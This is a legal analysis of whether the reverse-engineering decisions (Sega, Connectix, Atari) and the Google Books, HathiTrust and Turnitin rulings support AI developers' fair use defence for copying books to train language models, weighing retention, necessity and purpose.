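# Intermediate copying in copyright law and what neural networks retain

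## The argument from intermediate copying

Intermediate copying means copying a whole work as a step towards making a product that is not meant to contain it. The standard American example comes from video games. An engineer wants to write games for a console whose maker does not publish the technical requirements. She copies the complete program of an existing game for that console and studies the copy until she knows which instructions the console needs. Then she writes her own game, which includes those instructions but none of the original's creative material. American courts have excused this kind of copying, notably in the 1992 federal appeals court decision *Sega v. Accolade*.

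Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, defend their own copying in much the same terms. They copy books and articles in full and train a model on the copies. They say the model they then offer the public has learned patterns of language and many facts without keeping the works. A lot of money depends on this comparison. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November 2026, publishers asserting copyright in 10.8 million works were waiting for a judge to rule, without a trial, on OpenAI's defence.

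### What copyright forbids and what it excuses

The right at issue is the first listed in *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, the owner's exclusive right to reproduce the work in copies or authorize others to do so. An owner who sues must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work.

Copyright protects expression, the particular form an author gives to a work. It does not protect ideas, facts or methods, or the functional elements of software, which a program needs to work with other programs or machines. Anyone may report that the Giants won the pennant in 1951, to take an example from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news publishers' cases. Copyright still protects the sentences in which a sportswriter described the game.

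A program's text contains both protected and unprotected material. The engineer wants only the functional elements, but a machine that copies the program copies all of it, so she briefly reproduces someone else's protected code without permission. An intermediate copy therefore needs a defence even if nobody else ever sees it.

Training a model involves many such copies, which the U.S. Copyright Office describes in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025). Developers copy a work when they download it, move it between storage systems, convert its format, and load the finished dataset onto fast storage for training. During training, stretches of text also pass through the computers' memory. The Office thinks these may last long enough to count as copies too, depending on the hardware and software. Deleting everything afterwards makes no difference to infringement. Most of those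 who wrote to the Office agreed, or did not dispute, that collecting the data involves the reproduction right.

So the developers' case rests on fair use, the American defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. Under the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)* (2022), a fair use is not an infringement, and a court has to consider four factors in deciding whether a use is fair:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
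- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the defendant used, in relation to the whole;
- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh these factors together, and the defendant carries the burden of proof. OpenAI accepts that burden but says the copyright owner must first identify a legally recognized market that the use has harmed.

Most of the argument under the first factor concerns transformative use, a use with a further purpose or different character from the original's. The more transformative a use is, the less the other factors count against it. The Supreme Court's most recent guidance came in 2023, in a dispute over a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had made from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. Decades after he made it, his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court held that the licence served substantially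 the same purpose as the photograph, so the first factor favoured Goldsmith. It ruled only on the licence, not on Warhol's making of the portrait. The same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so lawyers in the AI cases argue at length about where one "use" ends and the next begins. The Court also said a defendant may justify copying by showing it was reasonably necessary to achieve a new purpose.

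### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The Copyright Office illustrates this with a much smaller function that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. Training might start from a guess such as sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000, compare its predictions with past figures, and arrive at sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500. The 50 and the 7,500 are the weights. A modern language model has up to trillions of weights, which start out as random numbers.

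The raw material is between hundreds of billions and tens of trillions of words of text, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the book authors' cases. OpenAI filed a separate brief with the same title on the same date in the news cases. The developer removes duplicates and converts the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. Each token is a number standing for a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and 50 tokens come to about 37 English words. The developer then cuts the text into excerpts.

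In each training step, the model takes an excerpt and computes a probability for every token that might come next. OpenAI's example is "drink red wine with", for which a half-trained model might give "chicken" 35% and "beef" 20%. The program then calculates an error, called the loss, which is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "beef", the loss is −ln(0.20), about 1.6. If the model had given "beef" 90%, the loss would have been about 0.1. The program then works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves it a small distance that way.

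A single training step changes a model very little. The Copyright Office uses the example of an excerpt from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". Training on it makes "people" slightly more likely after "There are few". Another book has the line "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", and training on that adjusts the same weights to favour "sights". Each step pushes the model towards the exact wording of one text, and general patterns emerge as steps accumulate over millions of different excerpts. To check that they do emerge, OpenAI measures the loss on text kept out of training, and it says it judges the process mainly by this test loss, not by the loss on the training text.

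Initial training produces a file of weights. Further training on smaller sets of material teaches the model to answer questions and refuse some requests. The model writes by the same prediction mechanism. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, publish the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI runs the models in this litigation on its own computers and sells access. Either way, the customer does not get the books and articles, though the developer may well keep them for the next model.

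### The four premises

The argument from intermediate copying takes these facts and fits them to the engineer's case. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The retention premise: the copied work does not remain in the finished product.
2. The unprotected-target premise: copyright does not protect what the copier takes away.
3. The necessity premise: the copier could not reach the unprotected material without copying the whole.
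4. The purpose premise: the product serves a new purpose and does not replace the original.

Conclusion: the copying is fair use, although the copier reproduced entire protected works without permission.

All four steps appear, unnumbered, in OpenAI's brief against the book authors, which cites *Sega* for the second. Microsoft (2026), a defendant in the same litigation, also relies on *Sega* and on a later decision about software that imitates a PlayStation. Adobe explicitly made the comparison with both decisions in its comments to the Copyright Office. The trade group Chamber of Progress made the claim most bluntly in *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO*: "Intermediate copying has always been fair use."

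The premises bear on different fair use factors. The unprotected status of the target matters mainly to the second factor, the necessity of the copying to the third, and its purpose to the first and fourth. Retention matters to the third and fourth, because a product that contains the work may make it available to the public. It also raises the separate question of whether the product is itself an unlawful copy. Because courts weigh the factors, a defendant with a weak premise can still win if the others are strong enough.

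They also call for different evidence. On retention, Google told the Copyright Office that no copy of the training data is present in a model, and OpenAI told it that weights are only "large strings of numbers" reflecting statistical relationships among tokens. The small size of the weights gives these claims some support. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of the image collection used to train it takes up roughly 80,000. A ratio of one to 20,000 rules out storing all the training data, but it doesn't show whether a particular picture or book was retained. OpenAI accepts that a model may encode a passage that appeared hundreds of times in its training data, which researchers call memorization, though it describes the circumstances as highly atypical.

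An expert can easily check the engineer's game by comparing the two programs side by side. Nobody can find a book in a model's weights by reading them, so researchers have to test what text the model will produce and how probable it makes the original wording. A court must then decide whether weights that can produce a passage count as a copy of it.

For the premise that the target is unprotected, the legal question mostly comes before the technical one. Anthropic told the Office that it uses works to analyse statistical relationships between words and concepts, which it called "unrelated to any expressive purpose of the work". Lawyers call this non-expressive use, meaning copying a work to analyse it rather than to convey its expression to people. Adobe said that training picks up facts such as how many fingers a hand has or what cars look like. Testing such claims requires first sorting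 what a model might learn into protected and unprotected material. Grammar and dates are unprotected, as is style according to OpenAI, while the wording of a paragraph is protected. Only then is it useful to ask which of these the weights hold. The engineer could give a court a short list of what she took from the program, but no developer can do that for a book.

Whether copying is necessary is partly an empirical question. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, copying was necessary in *Sega* because nobody could examine the program's unprotected aspects without it. OpenAI instead argues from quantity, saying that using entire books was reasonable because broad patterns emerge only across hundreds of billions or trillions of words. Meta told the Office that developers cannot reasonably license that much material work by work. These claims could be tested by training models on less text,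 or on text the developer has a right to use, and by examining the licensing market. In a similar test with images, researchers at Cornell trained a generator on about 70 million images under Creative Commons licences and reported performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 with less than 3% as much data. The Office regards the amount of data a developer needs as an open question.

This premise also raises a legal question that training a model cannot settle. A single game contains everything the engineer is looking for, whereas a developer needs many books and could leave almost any one of them out of the dataset without noticeable effect. Opponents of the developers told the Office that the copying is unjustified because no individual work is necessary. The developers reply that the mass of works is necessary and that it consists of individual works.

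The evidence on the remaining question, purpose, is mostly about what people do. OpenAI says that authors write books for people to read and enjoy, while it used them to distil patterns for general-purpose software. It cites its early research papers and its reliance on test loss as proof of its aims. The Association of American Publishers, whose members sell the books, compared unlicensed training to making authors subsidize their own competition. To decide between these descriptions, a court needs to know what the models' users ask for and receive, and whether sales, website visits or licence fees have suffered. In the news cases, an economist whom OpenAI hired found no effect of ChatGPT use on people's visits to the publishers' sites. The publishers' experts criticized his analysis.

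OpenAI argues that everything it did in service of a transformative purpose, including intermediate copying, is a single fair use. On that ground it defends even its downloads from Library Genesis, an unauthorized online library whose books went into GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It does not extend the argument to every output, and says that a claim that a model reproduced enough of a book to infringe would need a separate analysis. The US government filed a brief supporting OpenAI in September 2026 and draws a similar distinction between training and output. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the government urges courts to assess internal or intermediate copying separately from what a model shows the public. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag called the filing a "huge victory" for OpenAI and the AI industry, but noted that the judge is free to ignore it.

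## What the reverse-engineering decisions required

In *Sega v. Accolade*, decided in October 1992, the Ninth Circuit assessed a company's internal copies separately from its finished product, as the government now asks courts to do in the AI cases. The court, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, excused the copies that the game maker Accolade made while studying Sega's programs, but left Sega free to sue over the games Accolade went on to sell. About six weeks earlier, in *Atari v. Nintendo*, another federal appeals court had taken much the same view of copying for study, but it ruled against Atari because of where one copy came from and what ended up in the product. The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject in 2000 in *Sony v. Connectix*, a dispute over engineers who repeatedly copied one program for about six months.

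In each case, a trial judge had ordered the copier to stop while the lawsuit continued, and the copier appealed. The appeals courts were therefore deciding who was likely to win based on the evidence gathered so far, much of it from the copiers' own engineers.

### What Accolade copied and what it sold

Programmers write software in source code, which people can read. Another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine runs. Sega sold its games only as object code, on chips inside cartridges. A disassembler translates object code back into a form engineers can read.

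Sega licensed outside firms to make games for its Genesis console. Accolade considered a licence but decided against it because Sega insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. According to Judge Reinhardt's opinion in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992), Accolade's engineers instead bought a Genesis and three Sega games, wired a decompiler into the console's circuitry and printed out the code. They marked up the printouts to find code common to all three games. Then they loaded the disassembled code back into a computer, changed parts of it and studied the results.

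Accolade put what it had learned into a development manual. According to the employees who wrote it, the manual described only what a game had to do to work with the console and contained none of Sega's code. Accolade then produced its own games from the manual. The first was *Ishido*, which Accolade released for the Genesis in 1990 after releasing it for Macintosh and IBM computers.

At that point, if the employees were right, the product contained nothing of Sega's. Sega then changed the console so that the new Genesis III checked each cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A in a particular place and would not run a game without them. If it found them, it displayed a message for about three seconds that Sega had produced or licensed the game. Accolade learned of this in January 1991, when *Ishido* failed to run on the new console at a trade show.

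Mike Lorenzen, an Accolade engineer, had already noticed that the start-up sequence of every Sega game contained a short piece of code with no function he could identify. He had warned his supervisor that some future Sega device might need it. The engineers now returned to that code. In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade, Inc.*, the trial judge, Caulfield (1992), wrote that they disassembled and copied more of Sega's games to find it. They put the code into the manual as a standard header file for every Accolade game.

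The header file was about 20 to 25 bytes long, and the employees said it was the only Sega code in Accolade's games. The games ran from 500,000 to 1,500,000 bytes, so at most about one byte in 20,000 came from Sega.

Even in the standard example, the finished product kept a little of the copied work. Sega raised this point late, and the appeals court dealt with it in a footnote. It said that the code, 20 bytes of start-up instructions plus the four letters, appeared to be functional, since nobody had shown that there were many other ways to unlock the console. It added that the code was so short that copyright probably did not cover it, just as copyright does not cover single words and short phrases. On this reasoning, a product may contain unprotected pieces of the original. The court also said that its ruling did not protect Accolade from an infringement claim over the finished games, which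 Sega could bring when the case went back to the trial court.

### The rule and its two conditions

Accolade argued that intermediate copying cannot infringe unless the end product is substantially similar to the original. If the court had agreed, the retention premise alone would settle most of these disputes. The trial judge and the Ninth Circuit both rejected the argument. The owner's reproduction right has no exception for early stages. The Ninth Circuit had already held in 1979, in a case about blueprints for fortune-telling cards, that a copy can infringe even if it is only a preliminary version of something the copier means to sell. In Accolade's case, the disassembled file, the printouts and the modified files all counted as copies. The court held that copying object code in this way may infringe "regardless of whether the end product of the copying also infringes those rights".

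Accolade also argued that disassembly must always be lawful, because copyright does not protect the ideas and functions inside a program. The court answered that such a rule would deny object code the full protection Congress had given it. Accolade's third argument relied on a provision that lets the owner of a program load it into a computer, but the court said that disassembling and photocopying a program goes far beyond loading it. Accolade's only remaining defense was fair use.

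In Sega v. Accolade, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Accolade. Judge Reinhardt wrote that disassembly is a fair use as a matter of law when it is the only way to reach the ideas and functional elements in a copyrighted program and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them.

Accolade copied Sega's code to make its own games work on Sega's console. The court accepted that Accolade was a commercial competitor but focused on its direct use of the code, which was to study the console's requirements. It found no evidence that Accolade had tried to avoid doing its own creative work or paying a customary fee, and most of the games already existed for other machines. The public got more independently designed games as a result. Sega might lose some sales, but players usually buy more than one game, and someone who bought Sega's *Joe Montana Football* might also want Accolade's *Mike Ditka Power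 Football*. The court counted a use against the copier if it took over the market for a particular work, but not if it only let the copier sell works of the same type.

The parties fought harder over whether disassembly was the only way. The trial judge had found that Accolade could instead have "peeled" the chips, stripping them layer by layer to examine the circuitry, or used a clean room, where programmers receive a description of what the software must do and never see the competitor's code. The appeals court rejected both findings as clear errors. Peeling a chip produces only a diagram of the object code, which someone still has to translate. A clean room helps only after somebody has discovered what the software must do, which was the purpose of the disassembly. Sega also stressed Lorenzen's remark that an engineer could work directly from the zeros and ones but that it was "not as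 fun". The court took this to mean that a trained programmer could disassemble by hand. Even then he would have to write the result down, because nobody can remember millions of digits.

The court made this allowance for software because people cannot see a program's functional elements by reading its object code. By contrast, a reader of an accounting textbook can see its method and use it without reproducing the author's wording. If disassembly were always unfair, the copyright owner would gain a practical monopoly over functions that Congress had left free, without meeting the stricter standards for a patent. The court therefore gave Sega's programs less protection than it would give "more traditional literary works".

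Even within software, the excuse for intermediate copying covers only features that nobody can see from outside. Word processors, spreadsheets and game displays show much of what they do on the screen, so an engineer probably has no need to copy their code to understand them.

This makes the rule awkward to apply to books, since a reader can find a book's facts and ideas by reading it. A developer would have to argue that the statistical patterns it wants from an enormous amount of text are hidden in a comparable way. In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025), 15 law scholars who supported the owner of the legal research service Westlaw against an AI company, argue that the decisions do not carry over in the first place because they concern functional computer code. They add that if companies could excuse copying by saying that they wanted only the facts,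 the exception would override copyright entirely. The second argument is weaker against *Sega* than it looks, because the court there expected the copier to prove that it had no other way to get at the facts.

### How much copying counts as necessary

Sony tried to hold Connectix to a strict reading of "only way." Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, a program for playing PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. To write it, Connectix had to imitate the console's hardware and its BIOS, the built-in software that operates the machine. Judge Canby described the work in detail in *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp.* (2000).

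Connectix's engineers started around July 1, 1998. They bought a PlayStation, extracted the BIOS from a chip inside it and copied it onto their computers. They ran it with their own unfinished imitation of the hardware and used a debugging program to watch the signals between the two. Every time an engineer started a computer, it copied the BIOS into its working memory again. When observation was not enough, the engineers disassembled selected parts of the BIOS. They also used Sony's BIOS to find faults in their own software. While developing a Windows version, they made new copies daily because Sony's BIOS contained CD-ROM code that Connectix's own BIOS still lacked. In September 1998 Connectix asked Sony for technical assistance, and Sony refused.

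The Macintosh version was ready around the new year. It contained none of Sony's code, and Sony did not claim that it did.

The trial judge nevertheless ruled for Sony. He thought the engineers had gone beyond what *Sega* allowed because they had both studied Sony's code and used it to develop their product. The Ninth Circuit called this distinction artificial, since Accolade had also loaded its rival's code back into a computer and experimented with it.

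Sony also argued that many of Connectix's copies were unnecessary. It said the engineers could have copied its program far less often by disassembling the whole BIOS at the start, writing their own from what they learned, and using that to develop the rest of their software. Eric Traut, a Connectix engineer, gave this argument some support when he admitted that working with Sony's BIOS had been easier than writing a replacement first, and that disassembly was sometimes merely the fastest way to fix a fault.

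The court assumed that Sony was right about the engineering and still ruled against it. Canby wrote that *Sega* was concerned with "the necessity of the method", so the number of times the engineers applied the method was irrelevant. Most of the copies came from restarting computers, so on Sony's theory Connectix could have avoided most of its alleged infringement by leaving the machines switched on. The theory would also often push engineers towards the less efficient of two solutions, which the court considered wasted effort.

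After *Connectix*, a copier has to show that it could not reach the functional elements except by a method that involves copying, but not that each copy was indispensable. Connectix met that test easily. The BIOS displays nothing on the screen, and Sony admitted that little technical information about it was public. Connectix's engineers had tried a device that reads the signals entering and leaving the chip without copying the program, but it could not detect what happened inside. Sony did not dispute that access required copying.

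Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a nonprofit that supported the AI company in the Westlaw case, describes the test more loosely. It says the copying must be a nonpublic step towards a different purpose and must take no more than is "reasonably necessary" to reach the functional material. That wording fits the Supreme Court's recent language on justification better than it fits the reverse-engineering decisions. *Connectix* was more lenient about the number of copies, but the court still asked whether the functional material could be reached without copying, and found that it could not. The ruling is also of limited use to a developer defending the quantity of its copying, because it excused copying the same program hundreds of times, and the court did not have to consider a defendant that needed millions of different works.

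On the purpose of the use, the court found the Virtual Game Station "modestly transformative" because it let people play PlayStation games in new places and Connectix had written entirely new object code. Sony would probably lose some console sales, but the court regarded Connectix as a legitimate competitor in the market for machines that play Sony's games. Connectix had copied the whole BIOS many times, which counted against it, but the court gave this "very little weight", as in *Sega*, because the final product did not contain infringing material. A copier whose product did contain such material could not expect the same treatment.

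After the appeal, the trial judge dismissed Sony's copyright and trademark claims, according to GameSpot's *Connectix Survives Sony's Lawsuit*. That settled seven of Sony's nine claims, all in Connectix's favour.

### Where Atari went wrong

Nintendo used a program called 10NES to keep unauthorized games off its console. Chips in the console and in each authorized cartridge ran the program, and the console accepted a game only if the cartridge's chip sent the right signals. In *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.* (1992), Judge Rader recounted Atari's attempts to get past 10NES. In 1986 its engineers tried monitoring the signals between the chips, but this failed. They then removed layers from the chips with chemicals and examined the object code under a microscope, but could not understand enough of it. In December 1987 Atari took a licence from Nintendo that limited it to five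 new games a year.

Early in 1988 Atari's attorney asked the Copyright Office for a copy of the 10NES source code, which Nintendo had registered there. The attorney stated that Atari needed the code to defend an infringement suit, but there was no such suit. Atari's engineers used the source code to correct errors in their handwritten transcription of the object code. They then wrote their own program, called Rabbit, whose signals worked exactly like Nintendo's.

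The Federal Circuit heard the appeal because the case included patent claims, but it applied Ninth Circuit law to the copyright questions. It sided with Atari on copying for study, rejecting the trial judge's assumption that such copying always infringes. The court said that someone who rightfully has a copy of a program may take the steps necessary to understand its ideas and methods. An owner cannot get patent-like protection by putting an idea into a form that people cannot read and then suing those who try to decipher it. Atari's work on the chips it possessed was therefore a fair use, except to the extent that the Copyright Office's copy had tainted it.

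The court stated the limit in stricter terms than the Ninth Circuit would six weeks later. It allowed copying of protected expression only when "strictly necessary" to find out which parts of the work are protected, and any copying beyond that infringed.

The copy from the Copyright Office failed for a different reason. Atari had obtained it in breach of the Office's rules, so reproducing it was itself an infringement. The court also held that a person must possess an authorized copy of a work to claim fair use, so nothing Atari copied or derived from the Office's copy could qualify, however useful it was for understanding the program. For this requirement, the court relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision about a magazine that had knowingly printed excerpts from a stolen manuscript of President Ford's memoirs.

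*Connectix* also involved a tainted copy, but the result was milder. Early in the project, an engineer downloaded the entire PlayStation BIOS from the internet to test a disassembler he had written. Others began working from that copy but stopped when they found it was the Japanese version. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the download infringed. It said the copy played a minimal role, if any, in the product and that damages would be an adequate remedy. The two rulings are compatible because Atari's copy helped its engineers crack the program, while Connectix's did not. They leave some doubt about how to treat a defendant such as OpenAI, which defends its downloads from Library Genesis as part of one larger fair use. Under *Atari*, the source of a copy is enough to defeat the fair use defence for that copy, but *Connectix* suggests that a court may still let the product stay on the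 market.

Atari's finished product was the remaining problem. Rabbit ran on a different, faster chip and was written in a different programming language, so its instructions did not match Nintendo's line by line. The court still found two similarities that Atari could not explain by function. Like Nintendo's cartridge chip, Atari's shut down when it received an erroneous message from the console, although a program doesn't need this feature to unlock the console. Rabbit also contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from 10NES in 1987.

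Unneeded features of this kind are strong evidence of copying, because two programmers working independently would be unlikely to include the same ones. They also go beyond what a competitor may take. Atari was free to reproduce the process of unlocking the console, but Nintendo's particular arrangement of instructions was protected, since an expert had testified that there were many other ways to generate the signals. The court concluded that Nintendo was likely to prove that Rabbit was substantially similar to the protected expression in 10NES, even though Atari had rewritten the program in another language, and it upheld the order against Atari.

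Atari said it had included the extra instructions in case future Nintendo consoles required them. Lorenzen had made the same guess about Sega's unexplained start-up code, and he was right. By the time Accolade put that code into its games, a console that required it was on display at a trade show. Atari could only speculate, and the court refused to accept that as a reason for keeping Nintendo's instructions. Reinhardt also distinguished the cases because 10NES was an original program that generated an arbitrary key, whereas Sega's key was about two dozen bytes with no known substitute.

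### What happened to the copies

People often describe these cases as if the engineers made copies, used them and threw them away. In a brief, the Foundation for American Innovation calls the copying in *Sega* and *Connectix* "temporary" and points out that the AI company it supports turned its training text into numbers and discarded the text. A reader could easily conclude that the courts required the engineers to discard their copies.

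The three opinions contain no statement that the copiers discarded anything. Reinhardt describes Accolade's printouts and computer files but does not say what became of them. Caulfield's order barred Accolade from using or modifying Sega's disassembled code in any manner, which suggests that Accolade still had the code or that Sega feared it did. The order did not require Accolade to destroy or surrender the code. Rader also does not say what became of the Atari engineers' photocopies, handwritten transcriptions and computer files.

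The evidence suggests that Connectix, by contrast, kept its copies. When the trial judge granted Sony's injunction, he impounded all of Connectix's copies of the BIOS and everything based on them, which would have been pointless if the company had thrown them away. Connectix also had a reason to keep them, because it was already selling the Macintosh version and had not finished the Windows one. Most of its copies were certainly temporary in the sense that they were in working memory, which a computer clears when it shuts down. But the machines made those copies from a stored one that remained.

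Discarding the copies was not a legal condition either. The rule in *Sega* requires that copying be the only way to reach the functional elements and that the copier have a legitimate reason. Both requirements concern the situation before and during the copying. Accolade came closest to arguing from disposal when it cited older cases in which courts had looked only at the finished work. In one of them, *See v. Durang*, the Ninth Circuit had remarked that "[c]opying deleted or so disguised as to be unrecognizable is not copying". Caulfield dismissed this as a comment on a question that had not been before the court. On appeal, Reinhardt grouped *See v. Durang* with other cases in which the owners had sued only over the final work, and held that none of them changed the rule on intermediate copies.

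The contents of the finished product determined whether the owner had a separate claim over it. Sega reserved that claim for later, Sony never made it, and Nintendo was likely to win on it. The contents also affected how heavily copying a whole work counted against the copier under the third fair use factor. The courts also asked why the copier wanted the unprotected material and whether there was another way to get it, and in *Atari* the court asked how the copier had obtained the work.

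None of these decisions permits keeping copies indefinitely. No owner argued that keeping the copies was a separate wrong, so no court ruled on it. *Connectix* came closest. The trial judge had barred the company from using Sony's BIOS to develop the Windows version, and the Ninth Circuit lifted that ban with the rest of the injunction. Connectix could therefore keep using the BIOS for a second product, though one with the same purpose as the first. An archive kept for whatever a company may want to build next is a different matter. The best-known decision on a defendant that openly kept its copies concerns Google's scans of library books.

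The entries below compare the four premises of the developers' argument with the three cases. Because the appeals came so early, the entries reflect what the courts thought likely on the evidence they had.

| Premise | *Sega v. Accolade* (copier won) | *Sony v. Connectix* (copier won) | *Atari v. Nintendo* (copier lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retention:** the copied work does not remain in the product | Almost true. Each game kept 20 to 25 bytes of Sega's code, which the court considered functional and probably too short to protect. Other claims over the games stayed open. | True, and Sony did not dispute it. | False. Rabbit had equivalents of Nintendo instructions that it did not need for unlocking the console. |
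| **Unprotected target:** copyright does not protect what the copier takes away | True. Accolade wanted the console's compatibility requirements. | True. Connectix wanted the functions of the BIOS. | Partly true. The unlocking process was free for anyone to use, but Nintendo's arrangement of instructions was protected. |
| **Necessity:** the copier could not reach the unprotected material without copying the whole | True. Nobody can read object code without making a copy, and the suggested alternatives did not avoid this. | True of the method. The number of copies did not matter, even if another approach needed fewer. | True of the chips Atari rightfully had. The copy from the Copyright Office could not qualify, because Atari obtained it improperly. |
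| **Purpose:** the product serves a new purpose and does not replace the original | Accepted. Accolade sold its own games in competition with Sega's. | Accepted as "modestly transformative", despite likely losses in console sales. | Accepted for studying the program, but not for commercial use of Nintendo's protected expression. |

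## Why Google was allowed to keep its scans

Google began scanning library books in 2004, and by 2015 it had copied more than 20 million of them without asking the copyright owners. It kept an image of every page, partly so that it could extract the text again as its conversion software improved. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that both the scanning and the storage were fair use. Judge Leval reasoned that Google used the copies to give people information about the books that they could not otherwise get, and that hardly any of the text reached readers.

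Google kept the books it copied, and its book search works only because it stores their full text. Google won even though its product contains the original works, unlike Connectix's product, which contained none of Sony's code. The Second Circuit's ruling matters directly to OpenAI because the trial judge in its New York cases has to follow that court's decisions.

### Copies that nobody read

Courts had already excused stored copies in two earlier cases. Turnitin checks each student paper for plagiarism by comparing it with web pages, journals and papers that other students have submitted. If a school chooses, Turnitin also stores the whole paper to check later ones against it. Four high school students sued its owner, iParadigms. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected their claim in *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC* (Traxler, 2009).

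The students argued that storing a paper unchanged cannot transform it. Traxler answered that a use can be transformative in its purpose even if the work stays the same, and that this use was "completely unrelated to expressive content". No iParadigms employee read the papers, and the company sent the plaintiffs' papers only to their own teachers. The students had one plausible complaint about market harm, since a paper in Turnitin's archive is harder to sell to students who want to cheat. Traxler held that copyright does not protect against this kind of harm, because Turnitin reduced demand for the paper without supplying a replacement.

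The students also alleged that Turnitin might send a complete stored paper to any client who asked for it. They had no evidence that this had happened to their own papers, so the court ruled only on the archiving. The decision therefore covers an archive that people do not read, and it leaves open how a court would rule if people could read the papers.

HathiTrust is a digital library that universities set up in 2008 to pool the copies Google had made of their books. Anyone can search its more than ten million works, but for most books under copyright the results show only which pages contain the term and how many times it appears on each. In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), Judge Parker of the Second Circuit called the searchable database "quintessentially transformative" and stressed that the search did not put any new human-readable copies into circulation.

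The plaintiffs objected that HathiTrust kept four copies of its scans, on servers in Michigan and Indiana and on two encrypted backup tapes. The court accepted all four because the second server shared the traffic and the tapes protected against a disaster, but it wanted a reason for each kind of copy. HathiTrust admitted that searching did not require the page images, so the court considered those separately, as part of a service for people whose disabilities prevent them from reading print. It also set aside the trial judge's ruling on copies kept to replace lost books and sent that question back to him. A developer that keeps a library of training texts would get limited help from this decision unless it could explain what each set of copies was for.

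### What Google showed and what it held back

Google Books raised a harder question because it displayed some text. Google divided each page into eight strips, called snippets, of about three lines each. It then limited what a user could see:

- A search for a term showed at most three snippets from a book, and never more than one from the same page.
- Repeating the search, or running it from another computer, brought up the same snippets.
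- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten, which came to about 22% of the text.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all a reader needed.
- From 2005 it took any book out of snippet view if the owner asked.

A user could still see more of a book by searching for different words. To find out how much more, the authors' lawyers had researchers search the plaintiffs' books over a period of weeks. They never recovered as much as 16% of a book, and what they did recover was mostly in scattered fragments. Leval thought that even this figure overstated the danger. He wrote that a display of every word in a book would be little use as a replacement if the words were in alphabetical order. But if users could get a continuous block amounting to 16% of a book, he wrote, that "would raise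 a very different question".

The court relied on these limits when it applied the factors. Google had copied every book in full, which would normally count against it under the third factor, but Leval wrote that how much text it had made available to people who might otherwise buy the book mattered more. Under the fourth factor, he accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales, but he expected most of those sales to involve facts, which copyright does not protect. For example, a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can find the year, 1921, in a snippet from a biography. Leval repeatedly confined his conclusion to snippet view as Google then ran it, so a display with fewer limits would need a new decision.

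The authors also argued that hackers could steal the scans and put them online. Leval agreed that a copier who unreasonably exposed an owner to that risk might lose the fair use defence, even if the copier never intended it. Google then had to produce evidence, and it showed that it kept the scans on computers cut off from the public internet and protected them as it did its own confidential information. The authors' own security expert praised the system, and the authors could not identify any thefts. Google had also let the libraries download 2.7 million copies of their own books. The court accepted this because the libraries had agreed by contract to obey copyright law and guard the files, but it warned that Google could be liable if it knew of or encouraged misuse.

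These safeguards would not have been enough without a good reason for the copying. Google needed the whole text of a book to tell a searcher reliably whether a word appeared in it, and the search result was information about that same book. A language model's training seldom has such a direct connection to any one book. The closest parallel in the case is Google's ngrams tool, which charts how often people have used a word or phrase over the centuries. Leval approved of that purpose too, although the charts describe published books collectively.

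### Absent copies and confined copies

These cases and the reverse-engineering cases show two ways a product can satisfy the law. It can contain none of the copied work, as Connectix's program contained none of Sony's code, or it can keep the work but restrict access to it, as Google did by storing the authors' books on its servers and using software to control which lines users could see.

AI developers usually argue that their models retain none of a book's wording. If that is true of a particular book, there is no text to keep from users. If the model has memorized the book, the developer would instead have to show that the product limits what users can extract. Under the *Google Books* standard, which judges the product as it currently works, this means showing that a determined user who keeps trying for weeks gets only fragments too small and scattered to replace the book.

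Showing that a passage is absent from a model's weights takes different evidence from showing that it is confined there. If testers fail to get a passage out of a chatbot, that is good evidence of confinement, but the passage may still be in the weights. If they succeed, they disprove absence for that passage and weaken the case for confinement. Confinement is especially hard to show for a developer that publishes its weights, because the public then has what the developer would need to guard. The developer's own collection of training texts certainly contains the books, so the developer has to justify keeping them as Google and HathiTrust did, by showing that it has a purpose for them and keeps them secure.

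### Non-expressive use and the television archive

Matthew Sag's theory of non-expressive use covers both groups of cases. In his account, copyright protects authors' interest in the communication of their expression to the public, and a machine that only analyses a work does not affect that interest. Sag has been writing since 2009 about technologies that depend on copying works for analysis, and he represented scholars who filed a brief in the HathiTrust appeal.

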